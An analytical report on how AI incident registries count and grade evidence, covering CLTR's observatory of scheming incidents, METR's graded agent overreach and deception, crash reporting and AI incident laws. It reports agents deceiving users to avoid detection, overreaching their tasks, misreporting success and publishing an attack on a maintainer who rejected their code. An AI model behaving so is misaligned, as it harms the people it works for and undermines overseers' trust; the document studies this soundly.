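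The score also covers a third question, whether the system was scheming or just made a mistake. A log can prove that an agent deleted files, but it rarely shows why. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instruct the model to assume an ordinary error if in doubt, and they acknowledge that the line between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is blurred. Some incidents rest mainly on the reasoning a system wrote out before acting, which may not reflect what produced the action. Vaping injuries posed the same difficulty, because the patients were clearly ill but the cause was in dispute.

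The observatory already collects most of the data it needs to separate these questions. For every post, Claude also fills in fields for the type of evidence, the amount of harm, and the degrees of misalignment and covertness. The headline figure uses only the combined score, but CLTR could publish separate counts for incidents with a link to a shared chat, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider impossible to fake, and incidents with only a screenshot, which anyone can doctor.

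### The one incident that scored 8

Only one incident in the first five months scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping.

The evidence for this incident is much stronger than a typical screenshot. The agent posted both its proposal and its attack publicly, so other people could see them. Shambaugh wrote his own account. The agent's owner later released its system prompt (the standing instructions that shape how an agent behaves), which did not explicitly call for such an attack.

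The public posts and Shambaugh's account leave little doubt that the attack happened. The system prompt is weaker evidence about the cause, because the owner supplied it and had an interest in showing that the agent had acted on its own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude only that the evidence "appears to indicate" misalignment rather than malicious instructions. In the terms used for vaccine reactions, this is a confirmed event with a probable cause.

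The score includes none of this corroboration. Claude scores what is in a post, and the method has no step for changing the score when other evidence turns up. If the owner had admitted to ordering the attack, the record could still have shown an 8.

The Guardian's coverage added an error by describing the agent's target, Shambaugh, as its "human controller". Shambaugh had no control over the agent, and CLTR's paper correctly calls Shambaugh the maintainer. The blogger thinkingaides pointed out the mistake in *Controller Error* and reported it to the journalist, but the Guardian had not corrected it when the post appeared. The post also argues, reasonably, that the coverage was too lenient on the agent's owner. A score for scheming does little to settle that complaint because it does not measure how much responsibility the owner had. The post does not test CLTR's method.

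### Grading seriousness alone

A registry can grade seriousness on a separate scale, as METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* does. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It graded each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception (what the agent did to avoid detection).

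Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They range from an agent that stays within the bounds of its task to one that resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. In 25 of the incidents the agent overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

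The tiers do not grade proof, so an incident that METR knows only from a company's short description can have as high a tier as one it saw for itself. METR observed 18 of the incidents in its own tests. Another 24 came from public documents, nearly all from Anthropic, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR acknowledges that thin public information makes some incidents harder to grade. Readers can judge roughly how far to trust an incident from its source, but not from its tier alone.

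The difference matters because serious claims are often the hardest to prove. The gravest harm in CLTR's data is a murder-suicide that a lawsuit alleges was linked to a chatbot's replies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that ordinary failures could explain many of the more damaging incidents, such as one in which an agent misunderstood an instruction and wiped a drive.

### A rise from 65 to 319

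The observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of its data and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general rose by a factor of 1.3. An increase in general talk about AI misbehaving therefore cannot explain the whole rise in incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. Incidents grew by about 47% a month before adjustment. Adjusting for the daily volumes of screened posts and negative posts lowers the estimate to about 27%. The increase is too large and too steady to be chance, but the model cannot show what caused it.

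They suggest the count may have risen because models became more capable or more inclined to scheme, because more people used agents, or because users changed what they report. Companies released a series of new agents during these months, so wider use probably explains a good part of the rise. To test this, CLTR would need to know how many tasks agents performed, which only the companies that run the agents know.

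Reporting habits could still matter, because the comparison with other posts adjusts for how much people write but not for how well they document incidents. After a few well-known incidents, a user who would once have posted a complaint and a partial screenshot might post a complete log. This could raise the post's score from 4 to 5 without any change in what agents do.

### Moving the threshold

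A higher threshold would shrink the total a great deal.

| Minimum score | Incidents | Share of the published total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 698 | 100% |
| 6 | 182 | 26% |
| 7 | 30 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents (516) score exactly 5, the lowest score that counts, so small changes in how the model scores borderline posts could change the total substantially. The model is instructed to choose the lower of two scores if it is uncertain, which helps, but the total is still sensitive to these changes.

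CLTR published the number of incidents at each score only for the whole five months, so outsiders can't check whether incidents scoring 6 or more rose as fast as the total. The published figures are consistent with no rise in those incidents. If the 182 incidents scoring 6 or more were spread evenly, there would be about 38 in each 32-day period, and the number scoring 5 would have risen from 27 in the first period to 281 in the last.

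That extreme case is probably not what happened, and later coverage suggests the opposite. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory found a growing share of incidents involved more severe deception or misalignment. If this severity corresponds to the score, the number of higher-scoring incidents has recently grown faster than the total. A monthly table of incidents by score would show whether it has, and CLTR must already have the data for one.

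According to the scoring instructions, scores of 7 to 9 are the ones that should reliably indicate a trend over time. Only 30 scores fell in that range in five months, or about six a month, so a month with four and a month with nine could easily differ by chance.

### The check on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts with the same rubric. Nine language models then each scored the same posts three times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement with the experts' consensus of the nine models, at 0.77, and was also the most consistent across runs.

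This is good evidence that the model applies the rubric roughly as an expert would, but weaker evidence that it does so better than an expert, though the two figures might suggest this. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and an average is easier to agree with because it smooths out individual quirks. Picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also tends to overstate how well that model performs.

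The measure also gives little weight to disagreements between a 4 and a 5, which matter most for the count. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference has a weight of 1 and a three-point difference has a weight of 9. A model that often gave a 5 where the experts gave a 4 could still have a high kappa, although each of these disagreements would add a post to the count.

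Nor does the check show how many of the 895 posts are false positives. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they had identified, along with some irrelevant ones. In the full stream, only about one screened post in 200 scores 5 or more, so even a very low error rate could produce a large part of the total:

false positives ≈ error rate × number of screened posts

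| Share of screened posts wrongly scored 5 or more | False positives among 183,420 posts | Share of the 895 that would be real |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 92 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 183 | 80% |
| 0.3% | 550 | 39% |

These error rates are illustrative because CLTR has not measured the real one. A test on 52 posts would have been too small to distinguish between them. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant posts picked at random, a model with a 5% error rate would have had a 7% chance of making no mistakes.

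A constant error rate would inflate the total, but mistakes could account for most of the increase only if the error rate had risen too. In the first 32 days, about 0.2% of screened posts scored 5 or more, so the error rate then was no higher than that. If it had stayed at 0.2%, false positives would have risen from about 62 posts to 107, while incidents rose by 254.

It might have done. A chatbot getting a fact wrong does not look much like scheming, but an agent deleting the wrong folder and then reporting success does. As more people used agents, more of the ordinary errors on X would have been of this second kind, which the model may be more likely to mistake for scheming.

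CLTR could measure the share of real cases by having two people read all 895 posts, which would take a few weeks. Reading a random 200 would give the share to within about seven percentage points. Checking posts from both the first and the last 32 days would show whether the error rate had changed. To estimate how many real cases the model rejects, CLTR would need a separate sample of posts that scored below 5.

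### The "record" of July 2026

In late August 2026, CLTR reported 306 incidents for July, almost double June's 158. The OECD monitor recorded the July total as a single incident. The News International reported it under the headline *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), but the April paper had already reported 319 incidents in a period only one day longer.

The most detailed account of the August figures, IT之家's Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), resolves the contradiction. The observatory found a record 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. The table shows the published figures on the same scale.

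| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's daily rate was therefore about the same as the rate in February and March. The doubling from June was mostly a recovery from a low month, and the new record was only about 8% above the old one. The count had fallen by nearly half between the 4.9-fold rise reported in the April paper and the doubling in July, so a reader who knew only about the two rises could easily imagine steady, rapid growth.

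The running total supports this. IT之家 reported that the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. Several news reports describe the total as covering 2026, but it may go back to the start of the data in October 2025. The average from 13 March to 9 August was 6.4 incidents a day if the total starts in October, and between 6.9 and 9.0 if it covers only 2026, depending on how many of the winter's incidents fell after New Year. Either way, the average was below the 10.0 a day of February and March, provided that CLTR has not revised its earlier counts.

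News coverage of the August figures mentions neither the scoring model nor the search terms, so it is unclear whether the method stayed the same. Eastern Eye's definition of an incident closely matches the April paper's, which suggests that the rule had not changed. But, as with the MIT tracker, a newer model than Claude Opus 4.6 could score the same posts differently, and three-quarters of the earlier incidents were borderline. The search terms also include product names, so the search could miss posts about newer agents if CLTR did not update the list. That effect is probably small, because the list also includes general terms such as "AI". The fall in June and the recovery in July could therefore partly reflect changes in the method.

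The name for the incidents the observatory counts has changed, however. The April paper counted "scheming-related incidents" and reserved "loss of control" for a system that operates outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. By August, the observatory's figures appeared as "loss of control incidents", although the definition was much the same. One recent example in Eastern Eye is an agent that removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list so that its user could have the place.

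## Mandatory reports: automated-driving crashes and frontier AI laws

The Loss of Control Observatory can find only what people choose to post on X. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has since 2021 required companies that test or sell automated vehicles in the United States to report certain crashes, and it publishes most of what they submit. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents. Each of these rules has to set how sure a company must be before it reports.

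### What triggers a crash report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. The manufacturers and operators named in the order must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the crash meets a threshold for harm or damage. Companies that fail to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

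The duty to report starts when a company has "notice" of a crash, which means information from any source, including a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. An allegation is enough, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". Some people asked NHTSA in 2026 to add a verification step, but it declined because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh and checking them first would cause delay, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A crash can therefore enter the data on about as much evidence as a suspected case of a disease.

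This trigger is weak because it depends on what a company happens to learn. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes how Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up that programme to transmit crash data. A manufacturer with better data will report more crashes than one with worse data, even if their cars are equally safe.

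Still, a legal duty to report can reveal events that news-based registries miss. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026. Four were fatal, and the public had not connected any of them with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

### Several reports on one crash

Each report has a Report ID and a version number. If the company updates the report, the ID stays the same and the version number changes. A third field, Same Incident ID, links reports about the same crash from different companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that this link may be missing or wrong if, for example, a report lacks the vehicle's identification number.

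In practice, Same Incident ID seems to link reports of the same crash well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) combined all the automated-driving files up to August 2026. Keeping only the latest version of each report reduced the 3,773 filings to 3,336. Jang then removed reports that lacked verified engagement of the automated system or concerned parking lots, and merged the rest into 2,668 separate incidents. Same Incident ID had missed only five pairs of duplicates.

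Companies must update reports only for the more serious crashes, and only if they receive materially new information about certain fields, including injuries and whether the system was engaged. The update is due by the 15th of the following month. Companies don't have to look for new information. NHTSA expects updates to about 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of the more serious automated-driving reports. A field marked unknown can stay that way indefinitely, whereas polio officials must give every case a final classification within 90 days.

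### Whether the system was driving

The crash data include a field for engagement status, and one of its values is "Verified Engaged". This is close to a grade of evidence for the AI system's role, and analysts can filter by it. Jang did so and excluded 83 of the 3,336 reports.

NHTSA puts crashes in a separate "other" file if the company did not report the type of system. It also leaves reports out of its charts if the latest entry for the type of system is unknown. This keeps doubtful records out of the totals without deleting them. If a company later identifies the system, the crash can move into one of the main files and raise the count for a much earlier month.

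But a company can verify that a system was engaged even if a human was driving at the moment of impact. Under the order, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, or if someone tried to turn it on.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' written accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. In 107 of these, the automation was not operating before the impact, not counting cases where a human took over to avoid a crash. Others happened off public roads or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. Altogether, they excluded 24.5% of the incidents, so the data had a positive predictive value of about 75% for their question. Many of the excluded incidents may still have been valid reports under the order.

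Teoh and colleagues could do this only because the written accounts are public. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential, which Consumer Reports opposes. Companies also choose the wording. Jang used a language model to analyse the accounts, and it identified only seven of 26 crashes in which the coded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. NHTSA's coded fields are probably the safer source for determining which vehicle struck the other.

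### The break in June 2025

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. The table draws on NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which compares the old and new rules.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
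| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days, for both kinds of system | Five days, for automated driving only |
| Other automated-driving crashes | Monthly report of any property damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Crash known to several companies | Each company reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

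NHTSA designed the new damage threshold to filter out minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one, so the amendment changes the mix of crashes in the data as well as their number. The figures below are for a hypothetical fleet that drives the same way before and after the amendment.

| Crashes in a month | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Injury or damage over $1,000 | 40 | 40 |
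| Minor, another vehicle hit the automated one | 50 | 0 |
| Minor, the automated vehicle hit something | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |
| Share in which the automated vehicle did the hitting | 14% | 28% |

The last row assumes that the automated vehicle hit something, rather than being hit, in four of the 40 more serious crashes. The total halves, but the fleet seems to become twice as likely to be the one that hits something.

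The published totals rose despite the narrower reporting rule, because automated vehicles were driving much more. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 automated-driving incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, even though the narrower rule applied for more than six months of 2025. An industry association estimated that automated vehicles had driven 70 million miles in the United States by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025.

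A rough monthly series suggests the count then levelled off. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes up to June 2025. Subtracting these from Jang's 2,668 leaves about 1,175 for the next 14 months.

| Period | Rule | Incidents | Per month |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | Old | 537 | 45 |
| 2025 | Old, then new | 1,021 | 85 |
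| July 2025 to August 2026 | New | About 1,175 | About 84 |

The three counts use slightly different filters, so small differences between them mean little.

Crash counts for Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, can be adjusted for mileage. Jang found 455 driverless Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's researchers counted 56.7 million driverless miles over roughly that period, or about 8.0 crashes per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 648 Waymo crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles, or about 5.6 per million. This 30% fall is consistent with a narrower reporting rule, but better driving or different routes could also have contributed.

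In response to the amendment, Waymo (2025) announced that it would stop comparing its rate of all crashes, including those with only property damage, with the rate for human drivers, because no figures for human drivers leave out the same minor crashes. It expected its series for airbag deployments and injuries to continue unaffected, since those crashes would still be reportable. That seems right for airbags, but the order's text leaves a gap for injuries. If another car bumps a robotaxi, causing less than $1,000 in damage, and a passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the company may not have to report the crash.

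Tow-aways are a poor substitute for a measure of crash severity because operators often recover a robotaxi that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

The amendment also ended the reporting of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. Since this reduces the number of reportable crashes, the amendment cannot explain Tesla's high count in July 2026, though more cars using the driver-assistance feature might.

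### How sure a developer must be

AI laws also let a developer report before it has proof, but they differ in what it may still be unsure about.

| Law | What starts the duty to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link between a high-risk AI system and a serious incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
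| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Learning of a safety incident, or of facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one occurred | 72 hours |

The European wording allows for doubt about the cause, such as when a patient has been seriously harmed and the developer thinks its diagnostic system may be why. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 includes indirect harm, such as when a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because a system misread a scan. New York's wording allows for doubt about whether the incident happened. Vaccine safety specialists grade these two kinds of doubt on separate scales.

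Both phrases work like the criteria for a suspected case, but they are much vaguer. The anthrax definition lists the signs and tests required for each grade, whereas two developers with the same logs could fairly disagree about whether a belief is reasonable. California's law refers to "discovering" an incident, so a cautious developer might report on a strong suspicion while another waits until its investigation is finished. Counts from the three regimes would therefore not be comparable even if the regimes covered the same kinds of harm. A 72-hour deadline also gives a developer less time to rule out a false alarm than a 15-day one, so more of the initial reports made under it will probably turn out to be wrong.

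First reports can be incomplete or wrong, so later corrections are important. Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a company send an incomplete first report and follow it with a complete one, and requires the company to investigate. NHTSA requires a company to correct a serious crash report if it receives materially different information, for example about whether the automated system was engaged. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to, so a mistaken report could stand uncorrected.

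California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

The public will see far less of these reports than it does of NHTSA's crash data. Article 73 requires reports to go to national authorities but creates no public register. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Outsiders will be able to track the total number of incidents but not check or regrade individual ones.

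### Rules that wait for harm

A low standard of proof does not help if the law's definition of an incident excludes the event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that current laws have this problem. Under their reading of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer that knows for certain that someone stole its weights, but cannot see what the thief does with them, would have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

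In most cases, the EU Act also requires a report only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues found only one reporting trigger in the two laws that clearly does not require harm, which is SB 53's provision for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. They contrast this with WHO's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. A developer may have only a short time to prevent severe harm, so waiting for the harm defeats the purpose of the report.

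They wrote eight criteria of their own and applied them to ten incidents. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether the event was a near miss. Theft of model weights, loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction lead to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination | State-sponsored hacking with Claude; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda planted in AI training data |
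| Alert: share information or offer support | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer |
| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; an alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear role for AI and were harder to apply to harms that build up gradually. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and a reviewer judging each image separately might never have escalated any. The criteria therefore let reviewers group events with a common cause and judge them together. EU rules for banks already require something similar for related computer failures, whereas SB 53's definition of a catastrophe refers to a single incident.

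The criteria excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, which shows how easily a rule can treat "unknown" as "no". A health department might have kept the case as suspected. Excluding it may be the right decision about an international response, but a registry should still keep the record in case evidence of AI involvement appears.

This was a small test, and Gomez and colleagues both designed the criteria and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. They report in one place that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity test once grouped, and in another that neither reached the required level in any single category of harm. They also assessed the incidents against their own criteria rather than against the laws. The finding about confirmed harm is the stronger part of the paper because it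 comes from reading the legal texts and does not depend on the ten results.

### Old episodes in new counts

Axios reported in September 2026 that leading AI labs were reviewing tens of thousands of past episodes. Most may not qualify as incidents under any law, but even a small share could dominate a count by report date.

Suppose a regulator receives five reports a month. In September, a developer finishes searching two years of logs and reports the 48 qualifying events it found. September's total is 53, more than ten times August's, although the 48 events happened at an average of two a month. The backlog of AIDS cases had the same effect on reported totals in early 1993.

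NHTSA's order can produce such a jump because its deadlines run from the date a company receives notice of a crash, however old the crash is. SB 53's 15-day deadline similarly runs from the discovery of an incident. Whether developers must report events from before the law took effect is a separate legal question, but they could report them voluntarily.

Charting events by the date they happened would remove the September spike, but the review could still distort the trend. The 24 months that the developer searched would average seven events each, five from ordinary reporting and two from the review. Later months would average five until somebody searched them as thoroughly, so incidents would seem to fall by 29% right after those 24 months. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know which events came from the review, and California's anonymised summary may not include that.

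## How an AI incident record could carry graded evidence

Most incident reports that companies must file under AI laws will stay confidential, so public registries will continue to rely on news stories, court filings and users' posts. The table compares how disease surveillance and AI registries handle doubtful cases.

| Record | What settles a case | Who holds the evidence | What remains after a case is ruled out |
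|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | A laboratory test, with a fitting illness | Doctors and laboratories | The case leaves the count |
| SARS in the US, 2003 | A late blood test | Health departments and CDC | The number excluded, and data for later analysis |
| Polio | Stool tests, or an expert committee | Accredited laboratories | A "discarded" case that anyone can count |
| AI Incident Database | No formal step; editors adjust the wording | Companies, courts and witnesses | Possibly nothing, since editors may remove the record |
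| OECD monitor | No formal step; a model labels the news story | Companies, courts and witnesses | The original entry, often unchanged |
| Loss of Control Observatory | A model's score for a post | The user and the AI company | The number of posts rejected at each stage |

A laboratory can usually determine whether a patient has anthrax or polio, and it has no stake in the answer. No test can show that a chatbot's reply led to an injury. The best evidence is often a log of what the system did. The company that developed or deployed the system may have the only complete copy, and it may also be facing a lawsuit over the injury.

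*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) points out that independent AI incident databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. It also finds that few reporting systems in other industries both teach safety lessons and hold companies responsible, because fear of a penalty discourages companies from volunteering what they know. An AI registry will therefore have many more unresolvable cases than a polio programme.

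Registries could still record how far each case has progressed toward confirmation. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the data fields of two registries, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The registries shared only six fields, such as the date and the developer, and neither had a field for the strength of the evidence.

### A proposed format

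The format below is a new, untested proposal that combines practices from disease surveillance, vaccine safety and software security.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Three grades | One each for whether the event occurred, whether an AI system was involved, and whether the AI contributed to the harm |
| Criterion met | The rule behind each grade, and the document that satisfies it |
| Contested | Who disputes which claim, what they say, and since when |
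| Missing evidence | What could settle the claim, who holds it, and whether they have refused to release it |
| Definition version | The edition of the criteria that the editor applied |
| History | The date, old value, new value and reason for every change |

The three claims need separate grades for the same reason that vaccine specialists grade an illness and its cause separately. The next table gives criteria for each claim.

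| Grade | The event occurred | An AI system was involved | The AI contributed to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | An identifiable source describes a specific event | A source gives a specific reason to think so | A source describes how the AI led to the harm |
| Probable | Two sources with separate knowledge agree, or a record from the time supports the claim | An independent expert finds signs of AI, or a copy of the system's output supports the claim | An independent investigator or expert who has seen the main records concludes that it probably did |
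| Confirmed | A court or regulator finds that it did, a party with something to lose admits it, or an independent person authenticates the original records | The same, for the AI's involvement | A court, regulator or independent investigation with the original records finds that it did, or the developer or deployer admits it |
| Discarded | Good evidence shows that it did not, or the only source withdraws the claim and nothing else supports it | The same, for the AI's involvement | An investigation finds that something else fully explains the harm |

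Editors can check most of these criteria by looking for a document rather than judging how convinced they are. An arrest or a criminal charge does not count as a finding, and ten news stories based on one press release count as one source.

Three further rules keep the grades consistent:

- The grade for contribution can't be higher than either of the others, because an AI system can't have contributed to an event that didn't happen or that didn't involve it.
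- A lack of evidence never discards a claim. If nobody finds anything new, a suspected claim stays suspected.
- A denial turns on the contested flag but does not lower a grade. Otherwise, a company could downgrade any incident by issuing a statement.

Readers can use the definition version to see why a grade changed. If a later edition of the criteria required two experts instead of one to grade AI involvement as probable, some records would drop to suspected even though their evidence was the same. The registry should label this in each record's history as a definition change, not a reclassification.

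### When a company withholds its logs

Under these criteria, a company could keep some claims from reaching "confirmed" by refusing to release its logs. Claims could still be confirmed by other means, since users may have their own copies of a conversation, lawsuits can bring logs into court, and regulators can demand them. But some claims will stay "suspected" or "probable" permanently.

The field for missing evidence at least lets readers count the refusals. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a registry, and editors have confirmed the AI's contribution in 10 of the first company's incidents but only two of the second's. If the second company has refused to release logs for 15 of its 18 unconfirmed incidents, its record may look better mostly because of its secrecy.

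A company may have good reasons to protect its users' privacy, so its refusal is not evidence that the claim is true and should not change the grade.

### Disputed and rejected software flaws

In software security, the large public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list already has separate marks for contested and withdrawn claims. It gives each publicly known security flaw a number. Nearly 500 organisations can assign these numbers, and many of them make the affected software.

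The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) normally gives a maker the first chance to list a flaw in its own product. If the flaw is already public and the maker declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide whether the flaw exists. When an organisation can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should list the issue anyway, so that people can identify and discuss it. If a maker acknowledges a flaw, others should normally accept that. The proposed criteria similarly allow a company's admission to confirm a claim, but don't allow a claim to be discarded because the company denies it.

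An AI registry could copy the deadline, but it would lack the authority behind it. The body that takes over a CVE decision can often have someone test the software, whereas nobody outside an AI company can rerun a user's chatbot conversation from last year and be sure of getting the same replies.

A disputed record stays on the CVE list with a tag and an explanation, and programme members who display the record must show both. In a typical case described by the programme's original dispute policy, which the CVE Program (2022) has since replaced, a researcher reports a flaw, the maker replies that the software is working as intended, and there is too little information to prove either side right. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*. Rejection, by contrast, withdraws the record, for example because the flaw doesn't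 exist or already has another number.

Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted both kinds in January 2026 for runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026).

| Year in the CVE number | Records | Still disputed | Disputed, then rejected | Published and rejected without a dispute | Rejected before publication |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 69 | 517 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 108 | 547 |
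| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 85 | 1,545 |

About 0.3% of the records were still disputed. Beardsley suggests this may be because most records are sound or because disputing one is too much trouble for most people. The share would probably be much higher for AI incidents, because companies can face lawsuits and the cause of a harm is often unclear.

Rejections for 2025 more than doubled from the year before, but nearly all of them were identifiers that nobody had published, so the total would be a badly misleading measure of false claims. An AI registry should therefore count duplicates and clerical errors separately from discarded incidents.

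CVE records are less useful as a model for the history field. Beardsley had to reconstruct the changes from a code repository because the records have no obvious history of their own. According to ManKier's *cve-reject*, the manual for one of the CVE programme's tools, the programme removes a published record's data when an organisation rejects it. The number and a reason for the rejection remain, but researchers need more than that to work out which kinds of claim tend to be wrong.

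Members of the CVE Board have disagreed about records that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision, while others preferred to show users both sides. For AI incidents, showing both sides seems better, because registry editors have neither the evidence nor the authority to rule on most disputes. The dispute flag on an AI incident record needs to be more specific than the CVE tag, since a company may accept that its chatbot was involved and dispute only that it caused the harm.

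### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024, social media users shared an audio clip in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Many people believed it. Eiswert went on leave and received threats. A union leader told The Banner, a local news outlet, that AI had generated the clip, but the school system could not yet confirm whether the clip was real.

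In April, police charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. A year later, he was convicted of disturbing school operations and sentenced to four months in jail. Under the proposed criteria, the grades would have changed as follows.

| Date | New evidence | The clip spread and did harm | AI was involved | AI contributed to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | The school system acknowledges the clip; the union blames AI | Probable | Suspected | Suspected |
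| April 2024 | An outside expert finds traces of AI; police describe the effects of the clip | Probable | Probable | Probable |
| April 2025 | Conviction for disturbing school operations | Confirmed | Probable | Probable |

In January, the claim about AI was unverified but not contested, because the school system had not taken a side. A denial from the principal's union was not enough to raise the claim's grade. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist, told The Banner that he had seen executives and public officials falsely blame AI for comments attributed to them.

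The evidence in April was a little weaker than the police made it sound. The police chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic" and said that AI had generated it. But Hany Farid, a forensics specialist who helped to analyse the clip, said in Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI to make his boss* (2024) that the analysts had concluded it was suspicious and unlikely to be authentic. Finley (2024) reported in *An athletic director used AI to fake a high school principal's racist tirade* that one professor told police the clip contained traces of AI-generated content, with background noise added by a person. Another told them that someone had spliced several recordings together, which is possible without AI.

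The other two grades stay at "probable" despite the conviction because the offence was disturbing school operations, which a person can do without AI. Darien's plea doesn't count as an admission either, because it was an Alford plea, which The Banner explained as acknowledging that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. An editor who read the facts that the court accepted could raise both grades to "confirmed" if those facts included the use of AI.

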